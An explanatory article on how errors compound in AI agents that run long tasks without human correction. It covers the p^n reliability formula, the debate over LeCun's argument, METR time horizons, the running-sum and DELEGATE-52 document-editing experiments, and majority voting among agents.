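# How errors spread in autonomous AI systems when no person corrects them

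## What error propagation means and how it is calculated

Error propagation occurs when later steps of a task, other systems or people reuse a wrong result, so that one mistake leads to more. In artificial intelligence, it matters most for systems that carry out long tasks without anyone checking each step.

Suppose a clinic asks such a system to restock 3,000 tablets of a medicine. The system looks up the pack size in the supplier's catalogue and finds "10 × 10", meaning ten strips of ten tablets, but it records 10 tablets per box instead of 100. It then divides 3,000 by 10 and gets 300 boxes, ten times too many. It picks a wholesaler with 300 boxes in stock, places the order, and enters the delivery in the clinic's stock records. Only the lookup contains a mistake. The division is right and the wholesaler is a sensible choice for that quantity, so anyone who checked one of the later steps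 alone would find nothing wrong.

### Faults, errors, failures and agents

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong state it produces inside the system, and a failure is the wrong result that others see. In the clinic, the fault is the misreading of the catalogue, the error is the figure of ten in the system's notes, and the failure is the order for 300 boxes. Many errors never become failures. If the clinic had wanted five tablets, either reading would have led to an order for one box, and the error would have done no harm. Under the paper's definitions, a system can also fail while following its specification exactly, if the specification described the job badly.

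An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or a database. In the loop described in *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses an action, the tool returns a result, and the model chooses its next action from the goal and the whole record so far. The record carries errors forward because a wrong figure from step one becomes part of the input to step two. Ordinary software called the "harness" assembles the model's input and calls the tools. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and harness together as the agent, which is sensible because a fault can begin in either.

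Autonomy is how much a system decides and does before a person must approve or can intervene. Scales of it are older than AI agents: *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea machines from a distance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, named after the user's role, which run from an operator who directs everything to an observer who has activity logs and an emergency off switch. For the spread of errors, what counts is when a person can step in:

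- A person who approves each action sees "order 300 boxes?" before anything happens.
- A person who watches and can stop the system has the time between the order and the lorry's departure.
- A person who learns of the result afterwards has a storeroom full of tablets.

People move between these positions as they get used to a system. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. It reports that experienced users stopped checking each action but interrupted more often when something looked odd. According to figures from the study in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, new users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Even when a person must approve an action, they may not check it, because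 people tend to accept a machine's output without testing it, which is known as automation bias.

The clinic's bad order, as described above, was a reasoning failure, because the system drew a wrong inference from good information. Other kinds of failure could have led to the same order. In a reliability failure, a tool, model or data feed breaks. For example, the catalogue might return an old record from when a box held ten tablets. In an interaction failure, people and systems misread each other. For example, the manager might type "300", meaning strips, and the system might order boxes. A better model would help mainly with the misreading of "10 × 10", and hardly at all with the old record.

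### How mistakes build up along a chain

Call p the per-step accuracy, the probability that the system performs one step correctly. If nothing corrects mistakes, two steps both go right with probability p × p, and a run of n steps is faultless with probability

p^n.

At p = 0.99, which sounds excellent, a 100-step run succeeds 0.99^100 = 37% of the time.

One can also turn the question round and ask how long a run can get before its chance of being faultless drops below some level s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length, and solving p^n = s gives

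n = ln(s) / ln(p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With s at one half and p at 0.99, the answer is 69 steps. At p = 0.999 it is 693.

| Per-step accuracy | Chance that 100 steps are all correct | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 6,932 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it cuts the error rate tenfold and makes the horizon ten times longer. A test of single steps will therefore barely distinguish two systems that perform very differently on long tasks. The table also shows that a 99% chance of completing 100 steps without error requires an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps.

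### What correction changes

Now let the system repair some of its mistakes. Write e for the error rate, 1 − p, and c for the share of errors that the system catches and repairs before any later step uses them. Only the remainder gets through, so the run ends well with probability

(1 − e(1 − c))^n.

Suppose the error rate per step, e, is 1% and the share of errors a check catches, c, is 90%. The rate of uncaught errors is then 0.1% per step, and the 100-step run succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. Using a model that makes a tenth as many errors, without the check, would raise the success rate by the same amount.

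The value of c depends heavily on what the error looks like. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with deliberately broken tools, in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. If we use those figures for c, generously assuming that every flag led to a repair, the 100-step run succeeds 91% of the time with explicit errors and 66% with plausible wrong values. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, found a similar split. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they dropped details and skipped final steps when no signal prompted them. Ten tablets per box is a plausible value, so it will not trigger an error message.

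It also matters who does the checking. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that language models reliably fix errors attributed to an outside source but miss identical errors in their own output. This is why it helps to have an independent check, which uses different evidence or a different method from the system that produced the result. Dividing 3,000 by 10 again will always give 300 boxes, but comparing the order with last month's would expose the error.

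Repair only helps if it comes before an error causes irreversible failure. Wang and colleagues sketch a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about one run in ten avoids failure through 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about six in ten avoid it. They chose these numbers for illustration, but the rate of new errors is the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from repair.

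### LeCun's argument and the replies to it

The compounding formula is best known for its use in an argument against language models. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, Yann LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, applies it to tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one after another. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun calls these models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still making this argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

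The standard reply is that models can notice and repair mistakes. A participant in *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model reasoning in writing. It can put down a wrong answer, reconsider, and end with the right one, so the probability of error rises and then falls. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists its assumptions, which are that the error rate is constant, errors are independent of one another, and every error is fatal. Real systems violate all three, which can make failure either more or less likely than the algebra predicts.

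Evidence on whether an agent's accuracy stays constant during a task comes largely from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete 50% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant risk of failure per minute of human work fits METR's results well. On that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The model also predicts that the task length an agent can manage 80% of the time is about a third of its 50% length. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% length. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*,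 dropped the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk falls as the task proceeds.

METR's curves may not show a falling risk either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that the curves compare different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling risk. For example, if half of all tasks have a constant per-step accuracy of 0.99 and the other half 0.999, average success is 64% at 100 steps and 48% at 200. If all tasks shared the same constant risk, 64% at 100 steps would become about 40% at 200. The curve flattens because the successes at greater lengths come mostly from the easy half, even though the risk within each task stays the same. Zhao looked instead at repeated runs of the same task. For five leading models in one release of METR's data, the results suggested that risk rises within a task, under assumptions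 that the data cannot verify. In a later release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested mostly small or older models on artificial tasks and found that accuracy per step dropped from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last, though the p^n shape still fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

Nobody can yet say with confidence whether the risk rises or falls, so extrapolation is unreliable. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length agents can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of twenty.

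The formula assumes **independent errors**. If errors cluster instead, more runs are error-free, but the bad runs are worse. In the extreme case, with an average accuracy of 99%, one run in a hundred would be wrong at every step and the other 99 would be perfect, whereas the formula gives only 37% perfect runs for 100 steps. Errors do cluster to some extent in practice. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on the older model GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks explain part of such gaps, and self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its own earlier ones are in the text it reads, may explain another part. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) adds that errors concentrate in a few key tokens on which the rest of the text depends, so the decline in accuracy depends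 more on the number of those tokens than on total length. The clinic's task had one such point, the pack size.

Duan and colleagues found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents that worked in browsers and office software. The agents repaired 725 of the errors without help, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66%. Among runs with errors, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they repaired every error, 20.6% when they repaired none, and 18.0% when they repaired only some. Easier tasks probably account for some of the higher completion rate when every error was repaired. But the 20.6% completion rate without any repairs still contradicts the formula's assumption that every error is fatal.

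*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested six agents by having them take over from the middle of their own failed runs, without warning them that anything was wrong. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, recovered completely at most 7.7% of the time. Noticing the error helped little. Agents passed the final check in 15.6% of runs where they recognised the error and 12.2% of runs where they did not. These results are compatible with those of Duan and colleagues, who counted every slip, including text typed into the wrong box, while the takeover test used only runs that had already gone on to fail. Agents repair many small, visible errors quickly, but the errors that survive the first few steps are much harder to remove.

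LeCun's "not fixable" conclusion has another weakness, unrelated to repair. It takes the error rate e as given, but the formula only sets a horizon for each value of e and doesn't limit how low e can go. Sinha and colleagues instead take the same formula as a reason to expect small gains in accuracy to produce large gains in task length. METR found that the task length models can complete with 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

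### One mistake across many people

The number of wrong results also grows in direct proportion to the number of people a rule covers, even when the chain has only one step. Suppose an agency applies one automated rule to 500,000 people, and the rule is wrong for 1% of them. It harms 5,000 people, although the p^n formula gives each case a 99% chance of being correct. The formula shows how a longer chain raises the chance that one task goes wrong, but it doesn't count how many people the errors affect.

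Five hundred clerks who each made mistakes in 1% of their cases would also produce about 5,000 mistakes. But those mistakes would be spread roughly at random, and a second clerk who reviewed the file would usually get it right. A wrong rule affects everyone in the same circumstances, and running it again gives the same answer, so an appeal that goes back through the same system won't catch the mistake. An audit can also miss the problem, since an auditor who checks 100 random cases has a 37% chance of finding no mistakes, by the same arithmetic as the 100-step run. The one advantage is that correcting the rule corrects it for everyone from then on.

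The two kinds of growth combine when each wrong result becomes the input to something else, such as a bill, a letter or another system's decision.

### Why delay and irreversibility set the size of the harm

These formulas count errors but don't measure harm, and the same error can lead to anything from an extra phone call to a death. Much of the difference depends on the detection delay, the time between an error and the moment someone able to stop it notices. If the agency's rule sets a monthly payment, the 5,000 people receive 5,000 wrong payments in the first month and 60,000 by the end of the year, even though the rule itself hasn't changed. Autonomy matters because it affects this delay. An attentive approver can catch the error before it takes effect, while a person who learns of results afterwards may depend on someone to complain. A victim who notices the error on the first day but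 cannot halt the system does not end the delay.

How much of an error's effect remains after it is discovered depends on how much anyone can undo. Wang and colleagues observe that developers can reset a test database but cannot unsend a message, and that restoring an agent's own records to an earlier point does not reverse its effects on the outside world. A clumsy repair can add to those effects. In UndoBench, a benchmark they cite, agents that simply retried an action after losing the confirmation duplicated its outside effects in 53% of trials. The clinic can cancel its order for free until the lorry leaves. After that it pays for the return, if the wholesaler takes medicines back. An agency can refund a wrong deduction with interest, but the refund does not restore the home of a tenant who lost it by missing rent in the meantime.

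## Long tasks done by a single model: two experiments

Two experiments measured how a single model's accuracy changes over a long task when nobody corrects it. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers, an artificial task that allowed a clean test of why accuracy falls. In April 2026 Microsoft researchers published a test in which models edited real documents twenty times in a row. This task is closer to office work, and the scores measure how much of a user's material survives the edits.

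### The running-sum task

A model that fails at a long task may have chosen a bad plan, lacked a fact, or slipped while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure the slips alone, so they supplied the plan and the facts. The model's input includes a dictionary in which common five-letter English words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. The model keeps a running total that starts at zero. At each turn it receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the total and reports the result. If "apple" stands for 40 and "river" for −15, the words apple, river, apple should produce the totals 40, 25 and 65.

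The experiment used two measures of accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model gets the latest addition right, starting from whatever total it last reported. If the model wrongly reports 35 after "river" and then 75 after the second "apple", the final total is wrong but the last addition is right. One wrong total makes all the later totals wrong, even if the model makes no more mistakes. Turn accuracy leaves that effect out, so when it falls, the model is making new mistakes.

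The researchers first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Under the compounding formula, that corresponds to a per-step accuracy of at most about 95.5%.

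Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although nearly all the models did well on the first turn. The models were much more accurate when they only looked up numbers or only added them than when they did both.

Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. A constant error rate, however high, can't produce that.

### Errors planted in the history

The fall had two plausible causes. Language models often do worse as their input gets longer, and a model's record of a task grows with every turn. The record also accumulates the model's own mistakes, which might lead the model to make more. In an ordinary run, the length and the number of mistakes increase together, so nobody can tell their effects apart.

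Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by rewriting the record. Before asking for an answer at turn 100, they replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones, which were all correct in one version and included a chosen share of wrong answers in the others. The format and number of turns stayed the same, so only the errors differed. If accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a clean record, the drop was due to length. Any further drop as the share of planted errors rose was due to the errors.

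Both effects appeared. With a clean record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed close to perfect. With planted errors, even these large models became less accurate, and more errors lowered their accuracy further. Using a bigger model therefore prevented most of the accuracy loss from length, at least up to 100 turns, but didn't prevent self-conditioning.

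The researchers suggest that earlier errors lead to more errors because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The same tendency helps a model pick up a format from a few examples in its instructions. This explanation is a hypothesis, since the rewritten records show that errors in the history cause further errors but don't show what happens inside the model.

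Self-conditioning gives a mistake a second way to spread. In the clinic example, the wrong pack size did damage because later steps used the figure. A model that self-conditions can also make new mistakes in steps that are unrelated to the wrong figure.

There is some evidence of this outside the adding task. The researchers read annotated failures from three agent tests and judged that the agent kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes in roughly 48% of those from ALFWorld, a simulated household, 33% from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. These figures are much weaker evidence than the planted errors. They rest on the researchers' reading of failed runs, and an agent may repeat a useless search simply because it can't do the task.

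### What helped and what did not

Reasoning before answering helped most. Some Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have weakened the models' tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Removing each turn's reasoning from the record before the next turn may also have helped, because the model then works out each answer afresh. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

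Gemma3 12B also stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the last few turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. This works because the latest total is the only part of the history needed for the next addition. An agent that must remember a patient's allergy from forty steps earlier can't discard its history this way.

Asking the models to check their own work was less successful. At each turn, the researchers told the model to verify its last total, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary, before adding the next number. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows, and their accuracy collapsed sooner than without the checks. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Recalculating a long sum is itself a long task, and the same model was doing it from the same record.

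Majority voting brought only a small gain. At each turn, the researchers sampled several answers and kept the most common one, using about as much computation as written reasoning would have needed. One likely reason the gain was small is that every sample came from the same model and the same history, so the votes were far from independent.

The researchers also gave each model the whole list of words in one turn and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 with thinking managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six steps. If GPT-5's result came from a constant error rate, that rate would be about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 steps. Only the final sum counted, so GPT-5 may well have made more mistakes and corrected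 them along the way.

Adding a list of numbers has another weakness as a test of long work, because a model can add them in pieces and in any order. The researchers therefore also had models multiply a chain of small matrices, which is harder to split up. The results were similar. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but got much further with it.

All these scores date from 2025, and the results without written reasoning are now out of date. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested a newer OpenAI model on other tasks, again without written reasoning. It roughly estimated that GPT-6 Astra could complete half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had forecast that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. These estimates measure how much a model can work out without writing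 down its reasoning, which is different from self-conditioning.

### Twenty edits to a real document

Unlike the running-sum task, most office work doesn't have one right answer at every turn, and writing an answer key for thousands of edits would be very expensive. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) avoided the need for an answer key by having models make an edit and then undo it. Their test, DELEGATE-52, is named after the 52 kinds of work it covers, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

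One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model splits the ledger into one file for each category of expense, then, in a new session, merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. If it does both jobs perfectly, the result matches the original, so any missing entry or changed amount is damage done by the model. The next round trip starts from this returned ledger, including any damage, and might convert the amounts to euros and back. Ten round trips make twenty interactions, and nobody corrects anything in between.

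The model has no memory of earlier sessions, so it never sees its previous instructions or answers. A short visible history helped in the running-sum task, but it does not help here because the document carries errors from one session to the next.

For each kind of work, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that compares documents by breaking them into their meaningful parts. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. The researchers also tried using GPT 5.4 as the judge. On the harder comparisons, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores, and judges of this kind tended to overrate damaged documents, which still looked much like the originals. Asking a second model whether the ledger looks right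 would therefore be a poor check.

The test includes 310 sets of documents, and the researchers ran 19 models on it. The scores below, as published in April 2026, are the average percentage of the original content that six of the models preserved.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
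| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after twenty, so a buyer could have learned little from a short trial about which one to trust with a long task.

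### Where the damage came from

Individual runs lost most of their points in large, sudden drops, although the averages fall smoothly. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a document lost at least 10 points in a single round trip. These failures accounted for about 80% of the damage, and the round trips between them caused little or no loss. By the end, 55.2% of GPT 5.4's runs and 38.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's had at least one critical failure. The better models had about as many small errors as the others, but their critical failures came later and less often.

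Someone who checks only two or three of the twenty edits may well find no errors and miss the one that ruined the ledger. The type of damage also affects whether a person notices it. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a person might notice because the file is shorter. Most of the damage from the strongest models was content that was still there but wrong, and a quick look wouldn't catch some altered amounts in a ledger that still has every entry.

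Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000 tokens. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by roughly 0.7 points after two interactions but 3.6 points after twenty.

Irrelevant files also did more harm as the task went on. Each set of documents came with related files that the model didn't need, such as the organisation's policy on reimbursing expenses. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions, but by 6.3 points after twenty. Reorganising a whole document, as in splitting and merging the ledger, was harder than changing text in place.

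The researchers gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which a model could use to move ledger entries between files without retyping them. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by about 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. They had to read two to five times as much text when using tools. They also often wrote out files themselves when they could have run code, although GPT 5.4 used code far more than GPT 4.1 did. The researchers deliberately left out jobs that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the result doesn't show whether tools help with those.

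### Does the compounding formula fit?

After one round trip, GPT 5.4 had kept 94.3% of the content. If each of the ten round trips had kept the same share of what was left, it would have finished with 0.943^10, or 56%, but it finished with 71.5%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation predicts 72%, and it finished with 80.9%. The prediction is too low for all 19 models, and it becomes less accurate as the task gets longer. In a test of 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 still had 58.7% of the content, while a constant rate of loss would have left about 5%.

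The formula gives the chance that a run contains no error, while these scores measure surviving content, so critical failures allow a fairer comparison. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs had a critical failure. If the risk had stayed the same, 78% of runs would have had at least one by the tenth round trip, but Laban and colleagues found 55.2%. The risk among runs with no earlier critical failure, calculated from their figures, fell from 13.9% in the first round trip to about 5% per round trip in the last three.

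The failure rate among surviving documents can fall with each round trip even if no document becomes safer. Suppose that 40% of the documents carry a 30% risk of critical failure in every round trip, that the other 60% carry a 3% risk, and that these risks never change. Then 14% of runs would have failed after one round trip, 42% after five and 55% after ten, close to the measured 13.9%, 42.5% and 55.2%. The fragile documents fail early and leave mostly sturdy ones behind, as with the mixture of easy and hard tasks that Zhao pointed out in METR's curves.

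These proportions are invented to fit, and others would fit too. But the documents did differ widely. 17 of the 19 models edited Python code with almost no loss, while most kinds of document were badly damaged. The risk may also have fallen because most sets had fewer than ten different edits, so the later round trips repeated edits the document had already been through. It may also have fallen because a document that has lost content is shorter, and short documents were easier for the models.

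In the running-sum task, by contrast, the error rate rose as the run went on. Every run was the same kind of job, with no mix of easy and hard documents to flatten the curve, and the model could see its own mistakes. An error rate estimated from the first few turns would have been too low for the running sum and was too high for the documents, so a short trial can't supply the rate to use in the formula.

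The average doesn't help a user much either, because they need to know whether their own document is fragile or sturdy. In the invented example, a fragile document has a 97% chance of at least one critical failure over ten round trips, while a sturdy one has a 26% chance.

### Limits of the document test

After the paper drew much discussion, Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human checking, and says the test doesn't measure whether a model completed the user's task or whether the user was satisfied. It adds that the tools were basic, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and software built for a particular kind of document. This is plausible, since a program that compared the ledger's entries before and after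 each edit would catch many of these errors, but Microsoft gives no scores for such systems.

Laban and colleagues discuss several limits of the round-trip method. It works only for edits that can be undone, so it leaves out much ordinary work, such as improving the style of a report. When a score is low, researchers can't tell whether the edit or the undoing caused the damage. A half-finished edit is easier to reverse, so a poor edit can still score well. When the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits, it labelled 16.7% of them only partly done, so real performance may be somewhat worse than the scores. Real instructions are also vaguer than the ones in the test. On the other hand, few people would let a model edit their accounts twenty times without checking the results.

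Final scores rose by 57 points in 16 months, from 14.7% for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, released in March 2026. Even the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met the researchers' standard for delegated work in only 11 of the 52 fields. That standard was a score of at least 98% after twenty interactions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since, so these scores show what models could do in spring 2026.

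*DocOps* (July 2026), a separate test, found related problems in agents that use tools to edit files in their original formats. Performance dropped substantially when a task required an agent to keep track of a document's state over many steps. The agents repeatedly lost track of the document as a whole or damaged its structure. The tasks and scoring differ from those of DELEGATE-52, so the results can't show how much the newer models have improved on DELEGATE-52, but they suggest that better tools had not removed the difficulty by then.

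### Measuring tasks by human time

Both experiments measure the length of tasks in steps, whereas METR's time horizons measure it by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, to find a model's 50% horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

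A two-hour horizon means that an agent has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread it as how long the agent can run by itself, but the agent usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person. METR's rule treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. GPT-5's 2,176 additions would not count as a long task either, since several people could divide them up and combine their totals.

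A 50% success rate overall can also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The same kind of mixture would explain the DELEGATE-52 curve, and it means that rerunning the agent would often produce the same failure.

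The horizons have grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last estimate has a range of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show where its limit lay.

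Choices in the analysis matter more as the tasks run out. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November 2026 it published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

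When a task takes a person ten times as long, how much harder it gets for AI depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Difficulty therefore rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

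Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. His main evidence is OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, in which the length of task completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart would suggest. He and METR disagree less than his title implies, because METR already warns that its tasks are unusually clear and self-contained, that agents do worse on messier ones, and that their scores drop substantially when their work is scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

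A 50% chance of success is far too low a standard for an agent that works unattended, and a 99% horizon would be more useful. METR does not publish one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but a user can't determine from the rate of growth how long a task is safe to delegate today.

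The strongest results in both METR's tests and DELEGATE-52 come from work that software can check. In METR's November update, as Newsroom America reports, models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Laban and colleagues likewise found that models did best on code and other highly structured material. Developers can train a model on such work by rewarding it whenever an automatic test confirms the result. Users can run these tests too, so errors are often easiest to catch where models make the fewest. A ledger with a wrong amount, by contrast, still opens normally, and someone has to compare it with the receipts to find the mistake.

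## Groups of agents that come to agree on a false statement

Developers often put several agents on one task, either dividing it up or having them all answer the same question and comparing the results. The group should be more reliable than its members if the agents make different mistakes, because one agent may notice what another missed. If they share a mistake, or copy it from one another, the group can reach a false consensus, a stable state in which most of its members rely on the same false statement. Their agreement then makes the statement look well supported.

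### When a majority vote helps

The argument for groups rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785. Suppose an odd number M of voters choose between two answers, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. In the form given by *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(M, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(M − k), summed over k from (M + 1)/2 to M,

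where C(M, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of M. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. More voters bring the figure ever closer to 100%, provided that p is above one half. Below one half, voting makes things worse, and five voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a right majority only 32% of the time.

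Suppose the clinic has five agents read the pack size "10 × 10" and takes a majority vote. If each agent independently misreads it 20% of the time, the vote is wrong 6% of the time. But if all five run on the same model, and that model tends to misread this kind of entry, they may well vote unanimously for ten tablets per box.

Different models share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer did not always win the vote.

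Weaker models may have made that vote less accurate, since every model's vote counted equally. *SLMJury* (2026) reduced this problem by forming three-member panels from its five best models to judge whether answers were correct. The best panel scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If γ is the correlation between any two voters, n voters are worth about

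n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones, and a panel of any size is worth at most 1/γ. Nine voters with a correlation of 0.44 are worth two, which is the result in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Hard questions alone would make judges fail together, so that study compared the panel's accuracy with a simulation in which judges found the same questions just as hard but erred independently. The shortfall that remained was due to something else the judges had in common. *Odds Law* also proves that if some questions push the whole group below one half, no number of extra voters will rescue those questions.

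Voting can improve accuracy even when every vote comes from the same model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* used one model to classify speakers in recordings of council meetings, but gave it different examples and context in each of three set-ups. Between 24% and 30% of each set-up's errors were made by that set-up alone, and a majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single set-up. A designer can also require more than a bare majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 models to choose how many should have to agree when wrongly accepting a claim is worse than wrongly rejecting it.

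### What changes when agents read each other's answers

Voters in the theorem don't talk to one another, but agents in a multi-agent debate see each other's answers and may revise their own. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) recounts that early experiments found debate made answers more accurate, but that a later study found no significant difference between debate and independent answers once both used the same rule for combining answers.

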